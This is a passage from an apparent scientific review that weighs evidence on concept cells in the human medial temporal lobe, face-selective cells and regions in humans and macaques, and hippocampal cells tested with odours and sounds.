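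By this rule, a cell that responds to one person and to none of 90 other things could still respond to up to 3.3% of what the patient knows. That is about 330 people and things for a patient who knows 10,000, and 1,000 for one who knows 30,000. The bound for the Aniston cell is 3.75%, and it would be higher if some of the 80 pictures showed the same subject.

If a cell responds to only one other thing among 10,000, an experimenter would have to show 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. At the usual pace of about 100 pictures in half an hour, this would take about 48 hours of continuous testing.

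The bound also assumes that the experimenter picked the cell before seeing its responses, but published examples tend to be the cleanest of many. If each of the 132 responsive units from 2005 had responded to 3.7% of what its patient knew, six or seven would still have responded to none of 80 random pictures, and those would have made the best illustrations.

Selectivity is easy to find when a study uses very few pictures. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) used six, and 45% of hippocampal neurons met the criterion for responding more strongly to one picture than to the rest. The researchers note that they defined selectivity "only relative to other images used in the current study". The same qualification applies to every cell in this literature, including those tested with a hundred pictures.

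### How many things an average cell responds to

One cell's recorded responses are a poor guide to its true response rate. A grandmother cell might respond to only one thing in 10,000. If that thing is among the 100 pictures shown that day, the cell responds to 1% of them, a hundred times its true rate. Otherwise, the cell stays silent and nobody notices it. A sensible estimate therefore has to include the silent cells.

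Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate sparseness, *a*, the fraction of all the things a person has stored that a cell responds to. They first treated every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the data with Bayes' rule. For a single cell that responds to *r* of *S* pictures, this makes the probability of each value of *a* proportional to *a*^*r* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*). They extended this to whole sessions, which averaged 42 units and 88 pictures, by counting how many units responded to any picture and how many pictures drew a response from any unit. They then averaged the resulting curves over the 34 sessions.

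The estimate of a, the fraction of cells that respond to a typical picture, depends on the threshold for counting a response. With a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the mean estimate was 0.54%, and a had a 95% chance of being below 1.4%. With a threshold of three, the figures were 1.2% and 2.6%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that a most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If a is 0.54% and an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, and a typical picture would activate about five million of the billion or so neurons in the medial temporal lobes.

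The calculation assumes that a cell either responds or does not, that cells respond independently of each other, and that they all have the same a. The last assumption looks doubtful. With a at 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the average was about eight. The number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9), so about half the predicted number of cells accounted for nearly the predicted number of pictures. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good, but the mismatch suggests that some cells have many more triggers than the average and others far fewer. In that case, "50 to 150" describes the population but is a poor estimate for any particular cell.

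Waydo and colleagues also describe their estimate as an upper bound, because they showed patients familiar things, which draw more responses than unfamiliar ones, and because electrodes miss cells that never fire during a session. In the rat hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, while the human recordings typically yielded one to five units per electrode.

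The number of silent cells matters a great deal. In Scientific American, three of the 2005 researchers suggest that the number of cells per concept could be 10 or 100 times smaller than the estimate, perhaps close to Lettvin's 18,000. They also think that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts. If each of 10,000 concepts had 18,000 cells, there would be 180 million assignments among a billion cells, or an average of 0.18 concepts per cell. If the assignments were random, most cells would have no concept and most of the others would have exactly one. The data cannot rule this out for cells that no electrode has picked up, but it doesn't fit the cells that responded in 2005 well, because they responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average.

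### Lisa Kudrow and Dolph Lundgren

Showing pictures related to a cell's first known trigger is a more efficient way to find its other triggers than showing random pictures. The day after finding the Aniston cell, the researchers showed the patient many more pictures related to Aniston, and the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda, and another responded to two basketball players. One cell responded to Quian Quiroga and to other researchers who had been working with the patient.

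Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that fired to various photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also fired to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three men acted in the *Rocky* films. Another cell fired to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) reports a neuron that fired to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, and also to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain.

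Each second trigger disproves the claim that the cell responds to only one thing. One can always widen the label to cover both triggers, for example to "the two blond women from *Friends*". But a wider label implies predictions about new pictures, so the choice between such labels seems to be more than a matter of semantics, which is how the Scientific American article treats it. The label "the cast of *Friends*" is wrong, since the Aniston cell did not respond to the other cast members.

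Arruda and Quian Quiroga similarly argue that the Mr. T cell reflects an association from the patient's own experience and not a category, because a cell for "characters in *Rocky*" should have fired to Stallone. But Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, so a cell for the category "Rocky's opponents" would also fire to both of them and not to Stallone. Showing the patient a picture of Carl Weathers, who played Rocky's opponent in the first two films, would test this explanation.

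Another possible explanation for the response to Kudrow is that the cell responds to people with a certain look, since she and Aniston are both blond women of about the same age.

### Cells for faces that look alike

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, argue that many cells with several triggers work in this way. They showed patients ten photographs each of 50 celebrities and ran the same photographs through an artificial neural network trained to recognise faces. They arranged the faces on a flat map so that faces the network treated as similar lay close together. The network had no information about the people beyond their photographs, so two politicians from the same family would be neighbours only if they looked alike. For each cell, the researchers weighted every face on the map by the firing it evoked,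 then looked for a region with more firing than in 1,000 versions of the map with the responses shuffled. They call a cell's preference for such a region "region-based feature coding".

Of 1,577 neurons, 155 responded selectively to particular celebrities, 53 of them to one person and 102 to several. For 42 of those 102, the celebrities that the neuron responded to all lay in the same region of the map. These celebrities tended to share a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

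People tend to rate celebrities who look alike as more closely related (the patients' two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.40), so the effects of looks and associations are hard to separate. Cao and colleagues used both measures to classify 62 of the cells that had several triggers. Sixteen followed visual similarity alone, six followed conceptual association alone, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither.

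Faces that the patients had never seen provide better evidence. For 26 cells, the preferred region included some photographs from a set of 144 strangers. The cells fired slightly more to these strangers than to those outside the region, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a separate group of 658 neurons, 61 preferred a region on a map of computer-generated faces, which patients can hardly have had associations with.

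The same group reported a similar code for objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), which covers 3,173 neurons and four experiments. In three of the experiments, between 10% and 13.5% of the neurons preferred a region of the map. One cell that fired to chairs also fired to a photograph of apples in a room, which the network had placed among the chairs, but not to the other pictures of apples. The test with new images was weaker than the one with faces, as it involved 22 cells and gave a one-sided P value of 0.04.

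The result of such an analysis depends partly on which map is used. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (2026), which seems to use many of the same recordings as the object study, compared the neurons' responses with both visual features and semantic features from a language model. About a tenth of the neurons tested followed the semantic features, and responses in the medial temporal lobe as a whole matched semantic features better than visual ones. Chairs resemble each other in both meaning and appearance, so a cell that fires to chairs can have a compact region on either kind of map.

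### The reply, and an experiment with twins

Arruda and Quian Quiroga dispute the interpretation of the face study. They object that the patients saw each photograph only once and that the threshold for a response was low, at two standard deviations, so many responses could be false positives. They find the regions arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. They also point out that cells for a single person responded only after 438 milliseconds, which they consider too late for visual perception and more typical of memory.

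The objection about trial numbers applies to the position of a single face inside or outside a region, because patients saw each photograph only once. It does not apply to the claim that a cell responds to a person, which is based on ten trials because patients saw ten photographs of each celebrity.

Up to half of the 155 cells that Cao and colleagues selected as responding to particular people could be false positives, which is a serious concern. They first used a test at the 5% significance level, which about 79 of the 1,577 cells would pass even if none had any preference. But false positives would not respond more strongly to the right strangers, so the case for feature coding relies heavily on the small effect with new faces.

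The point about latency is less convincing. The 438-millisecond latency is for cells that responded to one person. Cells that followed conceptual association responded after 387 milliseconds, and cells that followed visual similarity after 264. Cao and colleagues see this order as evidence that the brain processes features first and builds its representations of people from them.

An experiment to separate the two accounts would have to vary how people look independently of what the viewer knows about them, using the same cell and showing each picture many times. Once a morning session had found a cell's preferred person, the experimenters could show strangers who look like that person, associates who look different, and the person's written name. A cell tuned to a region of feature space should fire to the lookalikes, and a concept cell should fire to the name and perhaps to some of the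 associates.

Identical twins would allow a cleaner test, and the face study's photographs of strangers already include some twins. The patient could learn both twins' names and life stories, and the experimenters could look for a cell that fires to one twin. They would then show the same photograph under one twin's name on some trials and under the other's name on the rest. A cell that responds to visual features should respond the same way under either name.

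Existing results cover parts of this test. The Halle Berry cell fired to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman but not to other Catwomen, and the Mr. T cell fired to Lundgren, who looks nothing like him. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also cite work in which researchers paired a cell's trigger with a picture the cell had not fired to, and within hours the cell fired to both. The second picture had not changed, so its visual features cannot explain the new response. These examples show that some cells respond according to what the person knows, but they don't show how many do.

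Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found that 339 responded to at least one picture. They removed 25 units that responded to more than one picture. Of the 314 selective units that remained, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name of what was in the picture. The proportion was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the nearby parahippocampal cortex.

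The look of a face or object can't fully explain the responses of those 86 units. As further evidence, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while patients recalled the cells' preferred items, in the five seconds before the pictures appeared. The other 228 selective units remain ambiguous. They may respond to visual features, or to the name but too weakly to meet the criterion.

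The count is weak evidence that each cell responds to only one concept. The pictures came from a screening session with 100 to 150 of them, but the researchers apparently judged selectivity from later sessions with at most 12. A cell that responds to one picture and not to 11 others could still respond to up to 24% of everything the patient knows. (This is the exact bound; the 3/n shortcut gives 27%, which is slightly high because there are so few pictures.) Niediek and colleagues also point out that any of the unresponsive units might have been a concept cell for something they did not show.

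### Whether to call them grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. On his definition, a grandmother cell stands for one thing, but many cells may stand for the same thing, and each may respond more weakly to similar things. In some psychological models of reading, for example, the unit for one word becomes partly active when a similar word appears. Asim Roy, who works on theories of neural networks, later argued that cells like the Aniston cell have a meaning of their own and that the brain uses them widely. On definitions like these, a second trigger such as Kudrow does not automatically disqualify a cell.

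Quian Quiroga and his colleagues prefer the term "concept cell" to "grandmother cell". In Scientific American, they argue that if only one neuron among billions responded to Jennifer Aniston, the chance of finding it would be tiny, so there must be many. They accept that a group of cells might respond to her and to nothing else, but they consider this very difficult or impossible to prove, and they often find cells that respond to more than one thing. Waydo and colleagues also describe the code as highly sparse but not a grandmother code. *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, a review by Quian Quiroga, compares concept cells with the older proposals of Konorski and Lettvin and emphasises the role of concept cells in forming memories. Barwich finds Bowers's argument for grandmother cells too weak, because showing that they are biologically plausible gives little reason to think they exist.

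Much of this disagreement is about the word, since neither side thinks that a concept depends on a single cell. A more substantial question is how much information another part of the brain could get from one cell's firing. If a patient knows 10,000 things and a cell responds to 0.54% of them, any of 54 things could have made it fire. If a second cell with an independent set of 54 triggers fires at the same time, on average only about 0.3 other things (10,000 × 0.0054²) would trigger both. Two cells would therefore usually be enough to identify the thing, which makes this a population code, though a tiny one compared with Sherrington's "millionfold democracy". Telling Aniston from Kudrow would probably take more cells, because the same cells tend to respond to related concepts.

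## Face-selective cells and regions tested with objects, illusory faces and millions of images

Before Kanwisher and colleagues named the fusiform face area, they checked that it responded more to faces than to objects, houses and hands. These comparisons did not control for practice, since nearly everyone has spent a lifetime telling faces apart and hardly anyone has done the same with houses or hands. A region for telling apart the members of any well-practised category would therefore have produced much the same scans. The expertise hypothesis holds that the fusiform face area is such a region, and predicts that it will respond more to other objects once people learn to tell them apart as they do faces.

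### Greebles, birds and cars

Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and colleagues tested the prediction with Greebles, invented objects grouped into families that share a main body shape and differ only in their smaller parts. In 1999 they trained five people until they recognised an individual Greeble as quickly as its family (beginners take about 200 milliseconds longer to recognise the individual). They scanned each person six times, from before training to after it, and measured how much more the face area responded to upright pictures than to upside-down ones. Turning a picture upside down keeps its visual details but makes expertise much less useful. At first this difference was far larger for faces than for Greebles. By the end, this gap between faces and Greebles had shrunk sevenfold in the right face area.

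A second comparison, between six trained people (one of them Gauthier) and six untrained ones, gave weaker support. When the researchers added up a statistical score over the whole region, the two groups responded almost equally to Greebles (12.7 for the trained group and 12.1 for the untrained). The groups differed mainly because the untrained people responded much more to faces, which the researchers put down to who happened to take part. The trained group responded noticeably more to Greebles only when the researchers compared the highest score anywhere in the region (1.61 against 0.96).

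In 2000 Gauthier and colleagues scanned 11 car experts and eight bird experts, who had about 20 years of experience on average. In the right face area, each group responded more strongly than the other to the category it knew well. This effect was about a third as large as the difference between responses to faces and to ordinary objects.

Expertise also predicted the response within each group. Outside the scanner, the participants judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bird or model of car. The better they were at birds relative to cars, the more their right face area favoured birds, with a correlation of 0.82 among the bird experts and 0.75 among the car experts. The two groups together had only 12 people. The correlation appeared only when people in the scanner attended to where the pictures were, not to what they showed. The researchers suggested that experts identify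 birds or cars automatically, whereas a task about identity makes everyone try to identify them.

### The replies, and an attempt to repeat the training

Kanwisher kept the label, and Tarr and Gauthier (2000), who argued for the other side, describe her as viewing the region as an innate mechanism that detects faces without identifying whose they are. Defenders of the label also pointed out that faces still drew the largest response, that Greebles look rather like faces, and that birds have faces. The last point doesn't explain the bird results well, because car experts' response to birds did not differ significantly from bird experts' response to cars. Another group scanned experts on butterflies and moths and found that their face area responded more to faces than to the insects, and that the patches of cortex active for each hardly overlapped.

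In *Activation of Fusiform Face Area by Greebles Is Related to Face Similarity* (2011), Brants and colleagues trained eight people on Greebles. The face area responded more strongly to upright Greebles than to upside-down ones both before and after training, as it did with faces. Participants also said that Greebles looked face-like. Brants and colleagues concluded that the face area responds to Greebles because they resemble faces, not because of expertise.

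Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result …*, dispute that this was a replication. They argue that Brants's participants followed a different training programme, which left out practice at the family level. Those participants took about 1,000 milliseconds to verify a Greeble's name, twice as long as participants in the original training. Liu and colleagues trained eight people on each programme, using asymmetric Greebles to reduce the likeness to faces. The face area's response to Greebles increased only in the group on the original programme, and only after training.

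Liu and colleagues also reviewed 18 articles that compared the face area's responses to upright and upside-down faces. Seven found a stronger response to upright faces, nine found no significant difference, and two found the reverse. Their own experiment found no clear difference for faces or Greebles. These results undermine both the 2011 study, which used the effect of inversion as a sign that the region processed Greebles as faces, and, equally, the main measure of the 1999 study. There is still moderate evidence, from small groups, that practice increases the region's response to some objects.

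If the expertise results are correct, the region responds to more than faces, and the exclusivity claim is false. The results also count against the narrow role claim, that the region serves only face perception. They don't contradict the response claim, because all these researchers located the region by its preference for faces, and faces still produced its strongest responses.

### Information in the weaker responses

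The expertise studies mostly measured how strongly the face area responded as a whole. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues instead looked at the pattern of stronger and weaker responses across the cortex. They divided each person's scans into two halves and compared each category's pattern in one half with the patterns in the other. The best match usually showed what the person had been looking at. Two kinds of object, such as shoes and chairs, could be told apart this way even in a part of the cortex that responded most to something else.

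Two objects can therefore produce equally weak average responses in the face area but different patterns of activity. This makes it hard to dismiss those responses as noise, and it suggests a population code in which faces and objects share the same cortex. But a computer analysis can extract information that no other part of the brain uses. Haxby's result shows that the area carries information about objects, which challenges its label as exclusively for faces but doesn't establish that it has another role.

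### Three and a half million images

The claim that the face area responds most to faces had the same weakness as the claims about concept cells, since it also covered pictures nobody had tested. By 2021 researchers had reported the area's responses to hundreds of stimuli, and a single non-face that drew a stronger response than any face would have been a serious problem for the claim. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), including Kanwisher, searched millions of images for such a non-face in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*.

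Nobody can view millions of pictures in a scanner, so the researchers built an encoding model, a formula that predicts the response to a picture. They first scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing each of 185 photographs at least 20 times. They put the same photographs through an artificial neural network that had already learned to sort pictures by their contents. Each layer of the network turns a picture into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for the weighted sum of these numbers that came closest to the region's average response, and checked the formula on photographs they had not used to choose the weights.

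They compared 60 networks in this way and chose ResNet-50, a common one. For people whose data were not used in the fitting, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at an average of 0.82 across the face area and two other regions. Ten academics who had studied these regions for years reached 0.77 when they arranged the photographs by expected response. The model's advantage was larger among pictures of the same category, where it reached 0.39 and the academics 0.23, so it had learned more than which pictures contained faces.

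Ratan Murty and colleagues then ran the model on 3,450,194 images of faces, objects and places. They inspected the 5,000 images with the highest predicted responses for the face area, and 200 spread over the top 100,000, and all of them were faces.

The human face area passed this test, but that wasn't guaranteed. The researchers repeated the procedure on units in another artificial network, choosing units that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects in the usual localising test. For those units, 85% of the top images were not faces. A preference for faces in a small test therefore may not hold in a large one.

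The pool included about 600,000 photographs from a face database, so a non-face could enter the top 5,000 only if its predicted response was higher than that of more than 99% of those faces. The search would therefore have missed an object that drove the region as well as an average face. The researchers partly dealt with this by removing the face database and searching again. The top 5,000 remaining images all contained faces, though a picture that contains a face usually contains other things as well.

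A more serious limitation is that nobody scanned a person looking at the images the model ranked highest. Ratan Murty and colleagues had planned to scan any non-faces among them, but there were none. Such scans would have exposed non-faces the model overrated, but not those it underrated, because those would not have made the list. The researchers expect the model to do badly on line drawings and other abstract pictures, and on faces implied only by context, because the network had learned from natural photographs.

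The search tested which images drive the region most, which is how selectivity is usually defined, and the label now has very good support for natural photographs. The weaker responses could still have a function. Ratan Murty and colleagues say that finding out which information the brain uses takes causal interventions, such as stimulation.

### Face cells and things that are not faces

A region can prefer faces on average without containing any cell that represents faces as a category. Macaques have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces in fMRI, and researchers can record directly from the cells there. The label "face-selective" holds up well with ordinary photographs. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* reports recordings from these patches in four monkeys that viewed 700 photographs of everyday scenes. Most of the photographs did not prominently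 feature a face, but those that did drew the strongest responses on average in all four animals.

Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm called XDream, which generates images, keeps the ones that make a neuron fire most, and varies them over many rounds. The resulting images drove face neurons strongly, but people did not find them very face-like. The Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* uses an imaginary "tennis neuron" to explain the difference between responding to a category and responding to appearance. A neuron for the category of tennis would fire to a racket and a ball, but not to a lemon, even though a lemon looks like the ball. Face neurons seem to respond more to appearance than such a neuron would.

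Ratan Murty and colleagues had also generated images for the human face area, and theirs were recognisably faces. The two experiments differed in species and in target, since one used single neurons and the other a model of a whole region. They also used different image generators. The one for the human region had learned to produce natural-looking pictures of things, while XDream can produce shapes that resemble no real object. The best natural image for a cell may well be a face even if the best possible image shows nothing we have a name for.

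### A box where the head should be

In most experiments on face cells, a face or object appears alone on a plain background. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, instead used large photographs of scenes. They moved each photograph while the monkey looked at a fixed spot, so that different parts of the scene fell on the cells' receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can drive a cell. In two monkeys, cells in the middle face patch fired when a face was in the receptive field. They also fired when the face was behind an object, or under a mask, basket or paper bag.

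To test whether the body was responsible, the researchers edited photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once on top of a body and once elsewhere. The cells fired more to the object on the body. Adding a body to a real face did not increase their firing, so the body seems to matter only when it is unclear whether a face is present. The cells also took longer to respond to a hidden face. Their response became distinguishable from the response to the rest of the scene after 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for a visible face.

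A cell that responded both to faces and to bodies just below its receptive field would produce some of these results. To test this explanation, Arcaro and colleagues showed headless bodies at different angles and positions. The cells tended to fire most when the missing head would have been in the receptive field, whichever way the body was turned, although they also fired somewhat in response to feet.

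These results refute the claim that the cells respond only to faces, if "faces" means faces visible in the receptive field. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that the cells help detect faces. A good detector would treat a body as evidence of a face, because a covered head usually still has a face. The claim about what the cells respond to should also include places where the rest of the scene implies a face.

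### Illusory faces

People readily see faces in electrical sockets and the fronts of cars. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, tested whether face cells respond to such objects for the same reason that people see a face in them. They recorded from 371 sites in eight monkeys and showed 100 pictures of objects with an illusory face, each matched with a picture of the same kind of object without one. The sites that preferred real faces also responded more to the objects with illusory faces than to the matched objects, which could easily be mistaken for a response to the illusion itself.

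But people's ratings of how easily they could see a face in each picture explained only between zero and about 2% of the variation in the cells' responses. The researchers then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which mostly destroys the illusion. Among people who said they had never mentally reassembled the pieces, the difference in ratings between illusory faces and matched objects fell to 15% of its original size. In the monkeys, the corresponding difference in firing fell only to 37% in the central part of the inferotemporal cortex and 57% in the anterior part.

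Most of what remained came from the "eyes". When Sharma and colleagues showed single quarters of the pictures, the quarters containing the eyes of the illusory face accounted for 75% of the cells' preference in the central part and 78% in the anterior part. Such a quarter might show a hole in a belt or the yolk of an egg, and people saw hardly any face in it. The cells apparently responded to object parts with certain shapes and contrasts, and largely didn't need two eyes arranged above a mouth.

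The researchers acknowledge that monkeys may see these pictures differently from people, in which case the mismatch would be between species and not between the cells and perception. Recordings from inside the human brain cannot yet settle this. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* found that the great majority of sites that preferred face-like objects to other objects also preferred real faces to objects, but that responses to face-like objects were also much smaller than those to real faces.

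Sharma and colleagues also fitted an encoding model to each site using only its responses to objects with no real or illusory face. The model predicted how strongly the site would prefer illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two parts of the cortex. This extended a 2023 finding by Vinken and colleagues that a site's responses to non-face objects predict how strongly it prefers real faces. If a cell had a special mechanism that was active only for faces, its responses to other objects should be poor predictors of its preference for faces. The results make more sense if the cell responds to general visual features that happen to be abundant in faces.

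### One axis or two

The results with objects therefore favour a general code, in which face cells encode every picture in the same way and simply respond strongly to faces. The alternative is a face-specific code, which the brain applies only after detecting a face. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested the two against each other using what they call a cell's preferred axis.

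The idea of an axis begins with a network that describes each picture by a list of numbers, as in the encoding models above. Shi and colleagues took 4,096 numbers per picture from a network called AlexNet and reduced them to the 60 combinations that captured most of the differences between pictures. Each picture is then a point in a space with 60 dimensions. If the point has coordinates f₁ to f₆₀ and the cell has weights c₁ to c₆₀, the cell's predicted response, apart from a constant, is

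c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀.

The weights define a direction in the space, called the encoding axis. The cell's response depends only on a picture's position along this axis, so pictures that differ only at right angles to it produce the same response. With two dimensions and weights of 1 and 0.5, pictures at (2, 0) and (1, 2) both give a response of 2. Chang and Tsao had confirmed that this happens with faces in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They constructed faces that looked drastically different but drew identical responses from a single face cell, so such a cell cannot be a cell for one person's face.

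An experimenter can work out a cell's axis from its responses to faces alone or to objects alone. The two axes should point in the same direction if the cell uses a general code, and in different directions if it has a separate code for faces.

Shi and colleagues recorded from two face patches in three macaques. In the main experiment, the animals viewed 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects for 150 milliseconds each, though one animal saw fewer faces. Over the response as a whole, the cells' axes for objects differed from their axes for faces. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the part of the feature space where faces lie, so an object drove a cell more the more it resembled a face in these features. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions. Axes derived from one category could not predict responses to the other.

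That result seemed to support the face-specific code, but an axis computed from one kind of picture might simply predict badly for a very different kind. The researchers checked this with face-selective units from AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction. The units' face and object axes agreed, so the method could have found a general code in the cells if there had been one throughout.

### The switch at 100 milliseconds

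Shi and colleagues calculated the axes separately for 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis pointed in roughly the same direction as the object axis. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed direction and its correlation with the object axis became negative. The change took less than 20 milliseconds and happened in many cells at nearly the same time. When the picture showed an object, the axis did not change direction.

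In the middle face patch, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning in the plane formed by the two most important dimensions. These cells at first fired most to the faces furthest in the direction separating faces from objects, but a few hundredths of a second later they fired least to those same faces. In the anterior patch, 57% of cells reversed, slightly later.

At the same time, the cells became sensitive to other differences between faces. One cell began to distinguish faces with close-set eyes and a sharp chin from faces with wide-set eyes and a round chin. It took 79 dimensions to describe 90% of the variation in the population's responses before the switch, and 91 after it.

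Shi and colleagues interpret this as a change of task, from detecting a face to telling faces apart. To test this, they trained a decoder to reconstruct each face from the cells' activity. Late responses gave better reconstructions than early ones when the decoder used many cells, but worse ones when it used only a few. A decoder trained on early activity failed completely on late activity, and vice versa. Any part of the brain that read these cells with one fixed set of weights would have the same problem.

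Strong firing alone did not cause the switch. The 100 most effective non-faces, which included animal bodies without faces, drove the cells harder on average than the 100 least effective faces, yet only the faces produced a switch. Monkey faces produced it reliably, dog faces less so, and illusory faces only weakly. This fits Sharma and colleagues' results, since a cell could respond to an eye-like hole through the general code without the patch going on to process the object as a face. It also means that a cell's firing rate, on which most measures of selectivity depend, can fail to distinguish a face from something else that excites face cells.

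### What each side was right about

The general account was right about the first part of the response to faces and the whole response to objects. It also explains why a cell's responses to objects predict its preference for faces. The object axis points towards faces, so a cell that follows it closely will usually respond strongly to faces too. But the object axis doesn't predict which faces the cell will prefer later in the response. The face-specific account was right about that later part, because after about 100 milliseconds the cells use a code that they don't use for objects. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Shahab Bakhtiari says that the two theories described the same thing at different times.

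The older argument about expertise had a similar division. Kanwisher's view, as Tarr and Gauthier described it, was that the fusiform face area detects faces without identifying them, while the expertise side emphasised telling individuals apart. The macaque cells appear to contribute to both, one after the other. We can't assume the same of the fusiform face area, because fMRI is far too slow to show a change within 20 milliseconds.

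These findings don't show that the cells are exclusive to faces, because the cells continue to respond to objects. "Face-specific" describes the code they use for faces after the switch. The switch itself may not be unique to faces. Shi and colleagues found that many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the stimuli they preferred, though usually less strongly and less consistently. If practice can produce such a switch, monkeys trained to tell apart a new class of objects should develop one for those objects. Looking for that switch would test the expertise hypothesis more directly than measuring the size of an fMRI signal.

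The size of the effect also depends on which cells the researchers included. For the main analyses, they kept only cells that preferred faces and for which an axis could predict responses to both faces and objects. This left 151 of 563 units in the session they report most fully. They found the same pattern in other sessions and animals, and with features from a second network trained on faces. This selection is reasonable for studying how face cells work, but the 62% is not an estimate for all the neurons in a face patch.

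The evidence that the switch happens is stronger than the evidence for what it does. Better reconstructions show that late activity contains more information about individual faces. But the monkeys only had to look at a spot on the screen, so their behaviour could not show whether they used that information. Johannes Fahrenfort, a cognitive psychologist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the switch could instead reflect a change in how the brain organises what it sees, or in conscious experience. Yuelin Shi replied that these descriptions may be compatible. The team hopes to train macaques to report when they see a face. Doris Tsao, who led the work, predicts that the code will switch whenever a viewer sees a face in a piece of burnt toast.

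## Hippocampal cells recorded in more than one task

Most recordings of place cells come from rats and mice in small boxes or on tracks a metre or two long. In these spaces, the animal's location is the main thing that changes from moment to moment, so a recording is unlikely to reveal whether a cell also responds to smells, sounds or the passing of time. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had tried other stimuli by hand. To find out how far location explains these cells' firing, researchers needed tasks in which something else varied just as systematically.

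### A map or a memory for relations

Two theories of the hippocampus make different predictions about such tasks. The cognitive map theory, set out in O'Keefe and Nadel's 1978 book, holds that the hippocampus stores an animal's surroundings as a set of places linked by directions and distances. The map also includes objects, smells and rewards, attached to places, so the theory never required place cells to respond to place alone. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, point out that it allows for "feature-in-place" cells, which fire more in their spot when something else is also there. The first place cell described was one of these, since it needed a hand on the rat's back to fire.

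Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen developed the main alternative, relational memory theory. On this view, the hippocampus binds together things that happened to occur together, such as people, objects, places and the order of events, and can reactivate these combinations later for new purposes. Space is then one kind of relation among several. In *Can we reconcile the declarative memory and spatial navigation views* (2014), Eichenbaum and Cohen observe that researchers who study the hippocampus as a memory system had worked largely independently of those who study it as a navigation system.

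Both theories predict that some cells respond to a smell in a particular place. Relational theory also predicts cells that respond to a smell wherever the animal meets it, while the map theory predicts that nearly all cells that seem to do this will turn out to depend on place when tested. In principle, the test only requires presenting the same smell in several places.

### Odours in different places

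In *The global record of memory in hippocampal neuronal activity*, Wood, Dudchenko and Eichenbaum (1999) recorded hippocampal cells while rats on an open platform approached cups of scented sand. Each cup had one of nine odours and stood in one of nine locations. The sand contained food only if its odour differed from that of the previous cup. Location did not affect whether there was food, so the experimenters could separate a cell's response to the odour from its response to the place or to whether the odours matched.

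Of 127 cells, 10 responded only to the odour, 14 only to the location and 13 only to whether the odour matched the previous one. About a third of the 127 responded to location in some way. Wood and colleagues concluded that non-spatial events are fundamental elements of what the hippocampus represents. O'Keefe and Krupic are less convinced, noting that the two cells most clearly selective for an odour also responded very differently depending on where the rat was.

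A later experiment from Eichenbaum's own laboratory was more favourable to the map theory. Rats shuttled between two boxes that each contained two scented pots. The food was in the pot with odour X in box A and in the pot with odour Y in box B. Only one of 52 cells distinguished the odours regardless of location, but 31% responded to an odour in a particular place by the end of training, up from 6% at the start. One cell fired when the rat sniffed odour X on the right-hand side of box A, but not in any of the other seven combinations of odour and position. A researcher who tested both odours only at that position would have called it a cell for odour X.

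The two experiments may disagree because the rats had to learn different things. In the first, location was irrelevant to finding food, whereas in the second, the rats could find food only by combining odour and box. Relational theory suggests that hippocampal cells represent whatever combinations a task makes important, which would be consistent with both results.

An experiment with sounds counts against this explanation. Rats heard four complex sounds on two platforms in different parts of a laboratory. Two sounds meant "turn left" and two meant "turn right" on both platforms, so the rats could ignore where they were. Even so, 87% of the responsive cells distinguished between sounds in only one of the four combinations of platform and turn, and the other 13% did so in two.

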